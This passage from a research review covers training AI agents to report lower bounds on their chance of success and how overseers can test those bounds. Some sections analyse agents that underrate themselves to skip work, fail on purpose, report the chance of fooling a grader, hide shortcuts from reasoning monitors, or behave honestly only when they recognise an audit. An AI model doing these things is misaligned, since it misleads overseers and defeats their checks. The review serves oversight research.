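| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Part of this gain comes from the length of an attempt. Failing attempts tend to go on longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After adjustment for both, the trained agent still did better than chance, while the untrained agent scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

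The form of the reward made little difference to AUROC. On WebShop, six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, against 0.56 for training without any reward for confidence. One of the six used the absolute gap between c and Y, which is quantile loss with equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates. The best report under this loss is always 0 or 1, but the version that used it still scored 0.84, about as well as the proper scoring rules, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. A high AUROC is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to state honest probabilities.

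Hathidara then trained the agent on its own new attempts in ALFWorld, with six attempts per task. Under four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But most of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best of them was only slightly better than always reporting 5.7%.

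The first three steps are a fairer test, because the length of the attempt barely helps predict success that early. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the early steps where the agent was most confident, between 56% and 66% now led to success, up from 49%. This is useful for sorting tasks, but an overseer who required a 0.75 chance of success still couldn't approve those steps. Among them, higher confidence didn't reliably mean a higher chance of success.

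The agent mainly got better at recognizing hard tasks early. At the first step, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, the untrained agent scored 0.61 in the early steps and the trained agents scored between 0.59 and 0.66. None of the trained agents met the criterion for improvement that the study had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both a success and a failure, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. In TextWorld, the same-task score rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

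An overseer deciding whether to accept a particular patch needs this missing ability. The trained agents' estimates weren't pessimistic either, since their average confidence was still above the success rate. The reward scored each estimate against the outcome of its own attempt, so it trained the agents to report their probability of success. A reward that compared the estimate with the results of all six attempts could have trained them to report a lower bound on that probability.

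### Other ways to train confidence

Most related methods train a model's confidence in a single answer or step. Hathidara describes RLCR, a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues that gives a Brier reward for stated confidence in answers to questions. Two methods from 2026 also cover tool use and longer reasoning. One of them, CAPO, derives the model's confidence from the probabilities the model gives to its own words, rather than from a stated number. These methods are easier to apply than training on whole tasks because the developer can score each answer immediately. But an agent can take many correct steps and still fail, so confidence in the current step may be a poor measure of that step's value.

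Many training methods use two networks, an actor that writes the answer and a critic that predicts how much reward the actor will get. Developers usually discard the critic after training. *From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) keeps it and uses its prediction as a confidence score.

The main task is to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal from a written description. People with diabetes need this information to choose an insulin dose. In one version, the reward falls smoothly as the error grows. An estimate 7.5 grams off earns about 75% of the full reward, and one 30 grams off earns about 1%. The critic learns to predict this reward, so a low prediction means a large error is likely. Its predictions ranked the model's estimates by accuracy better than the model's stated confidence or word probabilities did. Training on worked examples gave more accurate carbohydrate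 estimates but much less informative confidence.

It is convenient to add pessimism to a critic because the critic doesn't choose the answer. Dhaliwal and colleagues penalize its squared error, so it learns to predict the average reward. Training it with quantile loss could make it predict a low quantile instead, although that quantile would again reflect luck as well as ignorance. Their tasks require only one answer and have graded results, whereas a critic for a coding agent would have to learn to predict the outcome of a long attempt from a single pass or fail.

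### Ranking answers by a pessimistic score

A developer can also apply pessimism after the model has written its answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because a larger N gives the system more chances to find a bad answer that the reward model overrates.

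Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers before choosing. They train a small network on typical answers to reproduce part of the reward model's internal state. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as the measure of uncertainty:

pessimistic score = reward estimate − λ × prediction error

Explorers in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus, to seek out new situations. Yu and colleagues subtract it instead.

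They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and on two harder collections. They trained the error network only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512, the largest they tried.

| Ranking by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
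|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward estimate | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward estimate minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.5%, but this compares their method at its best number of answers, N, with the reward model at 512. With 512 answers for both, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, or 9.6 points. They also say accuracy kept rising with N, but in their results it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

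On the two harder collections, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most typical answer. The penalty may therefore help partly because it favors familiar formats. In one example, ranking 1,000 answers by reward alone put a long, wrong answer without the required format first. Adding the penalty dropped it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. The penalty resembles the proximal methods that penalize departures from a record, and it could work badly where the best answer is unusual.

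Larger error networks reproduced the reward model's internal state with about half the error of small ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger networks also predicted unfamiliar answers well, so their errors no longer distinguished those answers from familiar ones. Accuracy at N = 512 stayed between 80% and 81% when the penalty made up 60% to 100% of the score, but fell to 76% at 40%.

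The pessimistic score helps a system choose between answers, but it isn't suitable as a report. It has no fixed relation to the chance that an answer is correct, and Yu and colleagues don't measure how often it is a lower bound on the true reward.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate confidence intervals for the rewards of answers. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, allowing for some people being less reliable judges than others. Their system returns the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound. The expected loss compared with the ideal choice shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it.

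The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, which developers usually take from a trained network. The stated error rate also applies to each answer's interval separately, so the highest of N lower bounds may exceed its answer's true reward more often than that rate, as with the ten repairs. Even a valid bound would be on how much people like an answer, and people may like an answer that is wrong.

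A third option is to train several reward models and lower the score when they disagree. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles help. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce reward hacking (choosing answers that exploit a reward model's errors) but don't eliminate it. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share.

### What an agent can gain from a low report

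Rewarding self-ratings also gives an agent new ways to earn reward without becoming more honest, such as underrating itself to avoid work. Suppose the overseer lets the agent attempt a repair only if it reports at least a 0.75 chance of success. A working patch earns 1 and a broken one −3, so a repair with a 0.8 chance is worth 0.2 on average. If training also subtracts 0.3 for a long attempt, the agent expects to lose 0.1. It does better by reporting 0.7 and skipping the task. No scoring rule will penalize this report, because without an attempt there is no outcome to compare it with. The developer could make the agent attempt a random selection of the tasks it rates low and score those reports.

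An agent can also make a low report come true by failing on purpose. If it is rewarded only for accurate forecasts, it can report a 0 chance of success, fail, and get the maximum Brier reward of 1. If it instead tried its best at a task it had a 0.8 chance of completing, and reported 0.8, it would average only 0.84, because the outcome is uncertain.

Adding a reward for success can remove the incentive to fail on purpose, depending on the weights. Suppose success earns 1 and the forecast earns w times the Brier reward. On a task with chance p of success, honest effort earns p + w(1 − p(1 − p)) on average, while deliberate failure earns w. Deliberate failure therefore earns more only if w is greater than 1/(1 − p). This never happens with equal weights, but with w at 5 it happens on every task with a chance of success below 0.8. Tripling the penalty for overclaims makes the problem worse.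 For a task with a 0.8 chance of success, it lowers the threshold for w from 5 to about 2.3.

Hathidara gave the task and the forecast equal weight in the main ALFWorld runs, and the agent's success rate barely changed, from 20.1% to between 18.9% and 20.3%. This fits the calculation, although a small agent might not have discovered deliberate failure even if failing had increased its reward. A reward for tight bounds needs the same care, because an agent that reports a lower bound of 0.4 when its policy is worth 0.8 can make the bound tight by doing worse work.

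Scoring rules also reward an agent for reporting its estimate of the chance that the grader will accept its work, which may differ from the chance that the work is good. Suppose an agent has written a patch that handles the test cases and little else. It gives the patch a 0.9 chance of passing the tests but only a 0.5 chance of fixing the bug. Under the Brier reward, its best report is 0.9, and reporting 0.5 would lower its expected reward by 0.16. This training would teach the agent not to report the weakness of its patch.

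Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If these signs track the true number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a similar run in which the penalty couldn't depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

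This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and it concerned reasoning, not self-ratings. A Brier reward is harder to satisfy by silence, because the agent has to give a number, which is scored against the outcome. But the reward applies only to the reported number, so an agent that learns to write 0.57 when it believes 0.8 may still base its actions on 0.8. In the contract experiments by Barkan and colleagues, the models' stated estimates were a good guide to which contracts they accepted, but the models hadn't been trained to lower those estimates. A developer who trains an agent to do this would have to check whether it also declines more contracts.

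## How can a reported lower bound be checked?

An overseer can check a reported lower bound by comparing many reports with what happened, by estimating the value of the agent's actions from old logs, or by running a proof checker. Comparison with outcomes works for almost any agent but reveals little about rare disasters. Logs help only if they contain attempts similar to what the agent now plans to do. A proof can give certainty, but only about a formal description of the task.

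Whatever the method, the overseer needs to test validity separately on the tasks it approves. Suppose an agent reports 200 bounds with 95% confidence, and 190 of them are valid. If the overseer approves the 40 tasks with the highest bounds, and these include all ten invalid ones, only 75% of the approved tasks' bounds are valid. The optimizer's curse makes it likely that invalid bounds will be concentrated among the highest ones. The overseer also needs to check tightness, because an agent that always reports 0 will pass any test of validity. If an agent's bounds average 0.30 and 80% of the tasks succeed, the bounds are probably too loose to be useful.

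### What outcomes can reveal

One outcome can't refute a bound on an average. If an agent reports that a patch has at least a 0.8 chance of success and the patch fails, the bound may still be valid, since it allows up to a one in five chance of failure. To test the bound on an important task, the overseer can have the agent repeat the work in isolated copies of the program. If the chance of success is at least 0.8, the agent will succeed in 12 or fewer of 20 attempts at most about 3% of the time.

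When repeating the same task is impractical, the overseer can pool different tasks. Suppose the agent reports that each of 100 patches has at least a 0.8 probability of working. If every bound is valid, the expected number of working patches is at least 80, and the chance that 72 or fewer will work is at most about 3%. If the agent claims 95% confidence in each bound, the overseer has to allow for about five invalid bounds, and in the worst case those five patches never work. The expected number then falls to 76, and an alarm at 68 or fewer has a false-alarm rate of about 4%. These figures assume that outcomes are independent, which would not hold if, for example, a faulty test server made fifty good patches fail at once.

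Pooling can also hide a group of invalid bounds. Suppose 80 of the repairs are easy, with a true chance of success of 0.95, and 20 are hard, with a true chance of 0.3. About 82 patches will work, so the pooled test doesn't detect a problem. But only about 6 of the 20 hard repairs will work, and if their bounds were valid, the chance of so few successes would be about two in a million.

The overseer should choose the groups before seeing the results, because a search through thousands of possible groupings will turn up one that looks bad by chance. With ten groups, each test should have a tenth of the permitted false-alarm rate. The agent shouldn't assign tasks to groups, since it could label hard tasks as easy ones.

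### Testing the coverage rate

If the overseer can establish which bounds are valid, for example by repeating each task many times, they can check the coverage rate directly with a binomial test. Among 200 bounds with a coverage rate of 95%, about 10 will be invalid. The chance of 16 or more invalid bounds is 4.4%, so an overseer who raises an alarm at 16 will seldom accuse an accurate agent. If the true coverage rate is only 90%, the overseer will raise the alarm about 86% of the time.

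Bank regulators use a test of this kind. Each day, a bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, and regulators later count the days when its loss was larger. Under rules published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the international committee of bank supervisors, up to four such days in 250 put the bank in a green zone, which suggests no problem. Higher counts put it in an amber zone and then a red one, which almost certainly indicates a faulty risk model.

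The BIS rules set these boundaries to balance the risk of rejecting accurate models against the risk of accepting inaccurate ones. By the binomial formula, a bank with an accurate model leaves the green zone in about 11% of 250-day periods. A bank that exceeds its reported loss on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. Bounds on single outcomes are easier to check than bounds on value, because each day's loss shows whether that day's bound held. But even 250 days of results can't reliably reveal that a bank moderately overstates how often its bounds hold.

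### Tests that can run continuously

An overseer who repeats a binomial test after every task and stops at the first alarm will raise false alarms far more often than the stated 5% of the time. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that with many common tests, someone who keeps checking the results is certain to reject a true claim eventually. They recommend e-values, which the overseer can check at any time. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true.

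You can think of an e-value as the payoff of a bet against the agent. Suppose the overseer starts with an imaginary dollar, and the agent reports that every patch has at least a 0.8 chance of working. The overseer's money doubles each time a patch fails and shrinks by a quarter each time one works. If the true chance of success is exactly 0.8, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. If the true chance is higher, the average is less than 1, so the overseer can't expect to profit from betting against valid bounds.

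By Ville's inequality (1939), the dollar then has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20 dollars. If the true chance of success is only 0.6, the overseer will typically reach 20 dollars after about 30 repairs.

For a reported bound b, the general multiplier is

1 + λ(Z − (1 − b))

where Z is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. The overseer can choose any λ from 0 to 1/(1 − b), and it is 1.25 in the example. The choice may depend on all earlier results, as long as the overseer makes it before the next outcome. The test therefore still works if the bounds differ from task to task or if the agent learns along the way.

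Continuous testing can also save data. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, the overseer wants to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of either mistake. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280, while a sequential test needs about 138 on average.

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025) developed tests of this kind for banks' risk forecasts. They point out that a bank's losses and forecasts are neither independent nor identically distributed, which will also be true of a learning agent's work. Wang describes a trial on daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite stock index from 2005 to 2021. Forecasts based on a bell curve of returns failed the test within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Forecasts from a more careful model took longer to fail, and forecasts set 10% above that model's estimates never failed.

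So the test tolerates pessimistic reports, as an overseer would want. But it would also have tolerated a forecast ten times too high.

Overlapping tasks also make reported lower bounds harder to check. If an agent starts a week-long task every day, it makes several more reports before the first outcome arrives. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that when forecasts look more than one period ahead, multiplying the e-values no longer gives a test that the overseer can validly check at any time. The overseer can correct for this, but one of the corrections makes the test much slower to detect bad forecasts.

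### Failures too rare to count

Suppose an overseer wants to establish, with 95% confidence, that an agent deletes important data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n independent trials without a deletion would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so the overseer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4,740. For a limit of 1 in a million, the overseer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial takes an hour, running them on 100 machines would take more than three years.

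Even a successful test may not be enough, because an agent that does a million tasks a day could fail nearly 1,000 times a day without exceeding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The overseer can reduce the number of trials by deliberately creating dangerous conditions. Suppose the agent can lose data only when a backup is broken, which happens in 1 of 1,000 tasks. About 300 trials with a broken backup and no lost data would show that the agent loses data in fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases, and so in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. Ordinary testing would need about 300,000 trials to show the same. But the overseer has to know how often backups break, and the method covers only dangers that somebody has thought of.

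### Checking a policy that has never run

An overseer may want to check a bound before the agent acts. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy from attempts recorded under an old one. Its basic tool is importance weighting, which gives more weight to attempts that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one. To compute an attempt's weight, one divides the new policy's probability of taking each recorded action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. In a one-step task, an attempt has a weight of 4 if the old policy took the recorded action 20% of the time and the new one would take it 80% of the time.

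The weighted average reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, but the weights can become enormous, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) emphasizes. If the new policy doubles the probability of the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or about one million.

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by a fair coin toss at each of 20 steps, while the new policy always takes the first action. Only about one recorded attempt in a million will match the new policy, and all the others have a weight of 0. A log of 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of containing no match, which makes the estimate 0. If it contains one match, and that attempt succeeded, the estimated chance of success is about 105, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Averaging the estimates from many logs would give the right answer, but the overseer can't do this with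 only one log.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) defines high-confidence off-policy evaluation as finding a lower bound on the new policy's value that is correct with a preset level of confidence. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 that, according to *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020), cuts off very large weighted rewards and then subtracts a statistical margin. If rewards are never negative, the cutoff can't raise the average, so it can't make a valid lower bound invalid. It also narrows the range of possible results, which allows a smaller margin. But a low cutoff discards real evidence of success, and no cutoff helps if the log contains no attempts that match what the new policy would do.

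Other methods need less data but add assumptions. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves out situations that don't affect the total reward when calculating the weight. If only 5 of the 20 steps matter, the weight in the example falls from a million to 32. *Bootstrapping with Models* uses a world-model learned from the log to predict how the new policy would do. This needs much less data than importance weighting, but the confidence level is only approximate, and a bad world-model can make the bound invalid.

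*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that similar actions in similar situations have similar values. The designer chooses a way to measure distance and a limit η on how fast the Q-value can change with it. Suppose a recorded action is worth at least 0.8 and η is 2. An action at a distance of 0.1 is then worth at least 0.6, and at a distance of 0.4 the lower bound is 0.

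The overseer starts with deliberately low figures for the recorded actions and uses this rule to extend them to all other actions. The overseer then recalculates each recorded action's figure from its reward and the bounds on what follows. Each round can only raise the lower bound, which is valid no matter when the overseer stops. The overseer doesn't need to know the old policy, and the recorded steps need not be independent.

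Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between their upper and lower bounds is at most 2ηε/(1 − γ), where ε is the greatest distance from any possible pair of action and situation to the nearest recorded pair. If ten numbers describe each pair, halving ε takes about 1,000 times as much data.

The bounds are guaranteed only if η is large enough, which can't be established from the log. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot arm that moves a millimetre further than before, but it is a poor fit for a coding agent, because changing one character can break a working program.

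### Margins from past mistakes

Conformal prediction calculates a margin from an agent's past mistakes, without assuming anything about how the agent makes its predictions. Suppose the agent predicted its score, from 0 to 100, on each of 99 tasks. The overseer subtracts the true score from each prediction to find how much the agent overclaimed. If the fifth-largest overclaim was 30 points and the agent predicts 86 for a new task, the overseer subtracts 30 and gets a lower bound of 56.

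If the new task comes from the same source as the old ones, its overclaim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 5% chance of being among the five largest, so the bound holds with at least 95% probability. This is true even if the agent predicts badly, although the margin will then be wide.

The 95% is an average over tasks, so Claude Opus 5's large overestimate on the PHP task could be among the 5% of cases where the bound is allowed to be too high. An overseer can calculate a separate margin for each type of task, but a 95% bound needs at least 19 past tasks of that type. Like a report trained with quantile loss, the bound applies only to the score of a single attempt and will usually be 0 for pass-or-fail tasks.

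The guarantee fails if the agent's choices change which cases the overseer sees. Suppose the agent considers ten equally good approaches, makes independent errors in predicting their scores, and picks the one with the highest bound. The chance that its bound is invalid then rises from 5% to about 40%, as with the ten repairs.

The overseer can fix this by calculating the margin from approaches that the agent picked in the past, since their errors already include the effect of choosing. This works only while the agent keeps choosing in the same way from similar options. After a change, the overseer can reweight the old errors, but this brings back the problem of huge importance weights. The overseer can also widen the margin after every invalid bound and narrow it slightly after every valid one. This keeps the coverage rate close to 95% in the long run, although many bounds may be invalid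 just after the change.

### Work that comes with a proof

In proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a stated safety rule, such as never writing outside its own part of the computer's memory. The recipient runs a small checker on the program and its proof. The checker rejects a faulty proof, so the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program, as with AIXItl's proof check.

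*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a language model's answers. A Self-Proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a verifier, a program written by people. The verifier must be sound, meaning that for every question it rejects any wrong answer with high probability, even if the model has access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power.

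They tested the method on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, a model can supply −1 and 1, because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide 6, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to do this arithmetic and check that 6 divides both numbers.

| Training of a small transformer | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
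|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the share of answers it accepts is a lower bound on the share that are correct. An overseer can measure the share accepted without knowing any of the correct answers. In the last row, the verifier accepted 96.0% of the answers from a model that was right 98.6% of the time. The overseer can also be certain that each accepted answer is correct.

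Few real tasks have such a verifier. Soundness is much harder to establish when a person checks the work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers reviewers who make mistakes, and distinguishes their average error rate over tasks from a limit on false acceptances that holds whatever strategy the model uses. A model that has learned which mistakes a reviewer makes may fool that reviewer easily, even if the reviewer's average error rate is low.

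Researchers have also developed certificates for neural networks that control machines. One kind assigns a nonnegative danger score to every possible state of the machine. The score must be at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in any crash, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever crashing is then at most 5%, so the certificate proves a lower bound of 95% on the chance of staying safe.

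A checker has to confirm these conditions for every state, usually by dividing the possible states into small cells and proving a limit for each cell. With 100 divisions per variable, a machine described by two variables has 10,000 cells, and one described by ten has 10²⁰. Proofs about large language models are harder still. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a way to use a model's internal workings to obtain stronger guarantees about its performance, but notes that the approach doesn't yet scale to larger problems and models.

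Experts used to need months or years to turn a difficult argument into a formal proof, which a computer can check. In 2026, AI systems sometimes did this within days, even for new research mathematics. A coding agent might therefore be able to attach a formal proof to many small repairs, and the main difficulty would be deciding what each proof should show.

Suppose the agent proves that its repaired calendar program accepts exactly the dates allowed by a formal specification. If the specification makes every fourth year a leap year, the program will accept 29 February 2100, a date that doesn't exist, even if the proof is correct. A proved bound on the agent's value would depend on even more assumptions. The formal model would have to describe correctly how users and other programs behave, and the reward would have to match what the overseer wants. No proof checker can establish either assumption,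 but the overseer can test some of the assumptions by observation, for instance by counting how often users enter data in a form that the model excludes.

### Audits that an agent can't anticipate

Checks based on outcomes are much less reliable if the agent can recognize them. Suppose an agent gains 1 whenever an exaggerated bound gets its work approved, and the overseer audits a random 5% of reports. If an audit always exposes the exaggeration, the penalty has to exceed 19 to make exaggerating unprofitable. Suppose the agent also recognizes 90% of the audits and reports honestly during them. The overseer then audits only about 1 in 190 of the remaining reports, so the penalty would have to be about ten times as large.

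The overseer can avoid giving such clues by waiting until the agent has reported its bounds before choosing which real tasks to audit. Audited tasks are then no different from other tasks at the time of the report. If the audit requires new attempts at a task, the agent may still notice the repetition and work harder than usual, so the overseer should compare success rates in the repeated attempts with those in ordinary use.

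The audits can focus on high-stakes tasks, as long as the overseer corrects for this when estimating the overall coverage rate. They should also include some tasks with low bounds, since these may show that the agent is underrating itself.

An outside auditor may have to rely on a developer to do most of the evaluation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the auditor can verify a claimed success rate by rechecking a small random sample of the results. Suppose a developer claims that an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time, but the true rate is 70%. The auditor collects 600 fresh cases, and the developer reports the result of each. With 95% probability, the agent's actual success rate on these cases is below 75%. The developer then has to misreport more than 5% of the results to support the claim, and rechecking 59 results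 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one.

The auditor runs fewer evaluations this way but still needs the 600 cases. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange of questions and answers with the developer can remove that need when the cases come from real use. If the exaggeration is a tenth as large, the auditor needs about ten times as many rechecks and 100 times as many fresh cases.

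Generating test cases reduces how many cases the auditor has to collect, but not how many it has to recheck. The auditor and the developer can produce the same cases from a shared random number, so the auditor only has to generate the ones it rechecks. They can take this number from a public source such as a lottery draw, so neither side can select convenient cases. But the audit then verifies the success rate on generated cases, which may differ from the rate in real use. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the developer doesn't change the model once data collection begins.

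Disagreement between graders limits what an audit can detect. If the auditor and the developer would grade 3% of the cases differently, the protocol can detect only exaggerations of more than 6 percentage points. This limit matters most for qualities such as safety or cultural appropriateness, where even careful graders often disagree.

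## What does pessimism cost?

A pessimistic agent loses the value of the good actions that it declines or never tries. How much it loses depends on how it lowers its estimates. If it subtracts the same amount from every estimate, its ranking of actions stays the same and it only declines more often. If it subtracts more from unfamiliar actions, as a lower confidence bound does, the ranking also shifts toward familiar actions.

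The two calendar repairs show how subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate differs from reporting lower bounds. The agent estimated a 0.82 chance of success for the small fix and 0.90 for the rewrite, and the overseer requires 0.75. Subtracting 0.2 from both leaves the rewrite ahead, at 0.70 to 0.62, but the overseer now rejects both. With lower bounds of 0.78 for the small fix and 0.35 for the rewrite, the agent proposes the small fix and the overseer approves it. Suppose the original estimates were right, a working patch is worth 1, and a broken one is worth −3. The rewrite would then gain 0.60 on average and the small fix 0.28. The uniform cut loses the full 0.60 because neither repair is made, while the lower bounds lose the 0.32 difference between the repairs. An overseer who knows about the uniform cut can add it back, but the loss from lower bounds can't be corrected this way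 because nobody can tell how good the rewrite would have been without trying it.

### The price of a declined task

Suppose success at a task is worth 1 and failure is worth −1. If the true chance of success is 0.6, the task is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Now suppose an agent reports a lower bound of 0.45 on that chance and treats it as the true chance. It values the task at 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so it declines and forgoes the average gain of 0.2. If failure is worth −5 instead, the task is worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 on average, and the agent is right to decline whether it uses 0.6 or 0.45.

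If failure costs L, the task is worth accepting when the chance of success exceeds L/(1 + L). Using the bound instead of the true chance changes the decision only if this threshold lies between the two, which here means an L between 0.82 and 1.5. The agent forgoes the most, 0.27, at the bottom of that range. It accepts the task anyway if L is below the range, and it is right to decline if L is above it. A looser bound widens the range. With a bound of 0.05, the agent wrongly declines whenever L is between 0.05 and 1.5, and it can forgo as much as 0.58.

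In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar threshold for an agent that can hand a decision to a person. If handing over costs c and a wrong decision costs w, the agent should act when its chance of being right is above 1 − c/w. The threshold is 75% when a wrong decision costs four times as much as handing over. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost, whether the bias makes the agent overconfident or underconfident.

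### When is a bound more useful than an estimate?

For a single task with these payoffs, the overseer needs only a calibrated estimate. The average payoff, p − (1 − p)L, is linear in p, so only the average of the agent's beliefs about p matters. With L at 1, a repair with a known 0.6 chance of success is worth 0.2, and so is a repair whose chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. An overseer who uses the lower bound of 0.3 in the second case would reject the repair, losing 0.2 on average with no benefit in return.

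A bound is more useful when the agent's estimates are too high on the tasks that come up for approval, which the optimizer's curse tends to cause. Suppose the agent overrates every task by e and the overseer subtracts a margin d. The overseer's threshold is wrong by the gap between d and e, instead of by e. A wider gap causes more wrong decisions and a larger average loss on each, so the total loss grows with the square of the gap if true chances are spread evenly around the threshold. The margin therefore helps as long as d is less than 2e. If the agent overrates itself by 20 points, a margin of 20 is best, any margin below 40 improves the overseer's decisions, and a margin above 40 makes them worse than accepting the agent's estimates unadjusted.

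A bound also helps when many tasks share the same uncertainty and too many failures would be intolerable. Suppose a company will lose a client if fewer than 50 of 100 repairs work. If each repair has a known 0.6 chance of working, this happens about 2% of the time. Now suppose the repairs either all have a 0.9 chance or all have a 0.3 chance, and the two cases are equally likely. The estimate for each repair is still 0.6, but the company loses the client about half the time.

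It is better still for the overseer to receive both figures, because the overseer can use the gap between them to see where more information would be worth gathering. In the table, a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1, and running a test that reveals a repair's true chance of success subtracts 0.1.

| Repair | Possible chances of success | Estimate | Lower bound | Best response | Average gain |
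|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Approve | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.9 or 0.3, equally likely | 0.6 | 0.3 | Test, then approve if it is 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Decline | 0 |

An overseer who sees both the estimate and the lower bound for each repair gains 0.5 in total. An overseer who sees only the estimates can't tell the first repair from the second, and one who sees only the bounds can't tell the second from the third, so either can gain at most 0.4.

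### Margins on top of margins

Caution compounds when several people each add a margin without knowing about the others. The tripled penalty for overclaims leads an agent to divide its odds by three, so if a patch has a 0.9 chance of working, the agent reports 0.75. A reviewer who applies the same discount passes on 0.5, and a manager who applies it again works with 0.25. If the manager requires 0.75 after all three discounts, only patches with a true chance above 98.8% get through.

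The same happens with statistical margins. Suppose the agent, the reviewer and the manager each subtract 1.645 standard errors, which is the right margin for 95% confidence if errors follow a bell curve. The final bound is then nearly five standard errors below the estimate. It exceeds the true value only about once in 2.5 million cases, which is far more confidence than anyone asked for.

Margins also add up when a project has several steps. If ten steps must all succeed and each has a 0.98 chance, the project has a chance of about 0.82. If the agent reports a lower bound of 0.93 for each step, multiplying the bounds gives 0.48. That is far too low if the errors are independent, since all ten estimates will rarely be too high at once. It is better to calculate one margin for the whole project. Likewise, the agent and the reviewer should pass on the estimate and the margin as separate numbers,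 so that only the person who decides subtracts the margin.

### Measured losses in offline reinforcement learning

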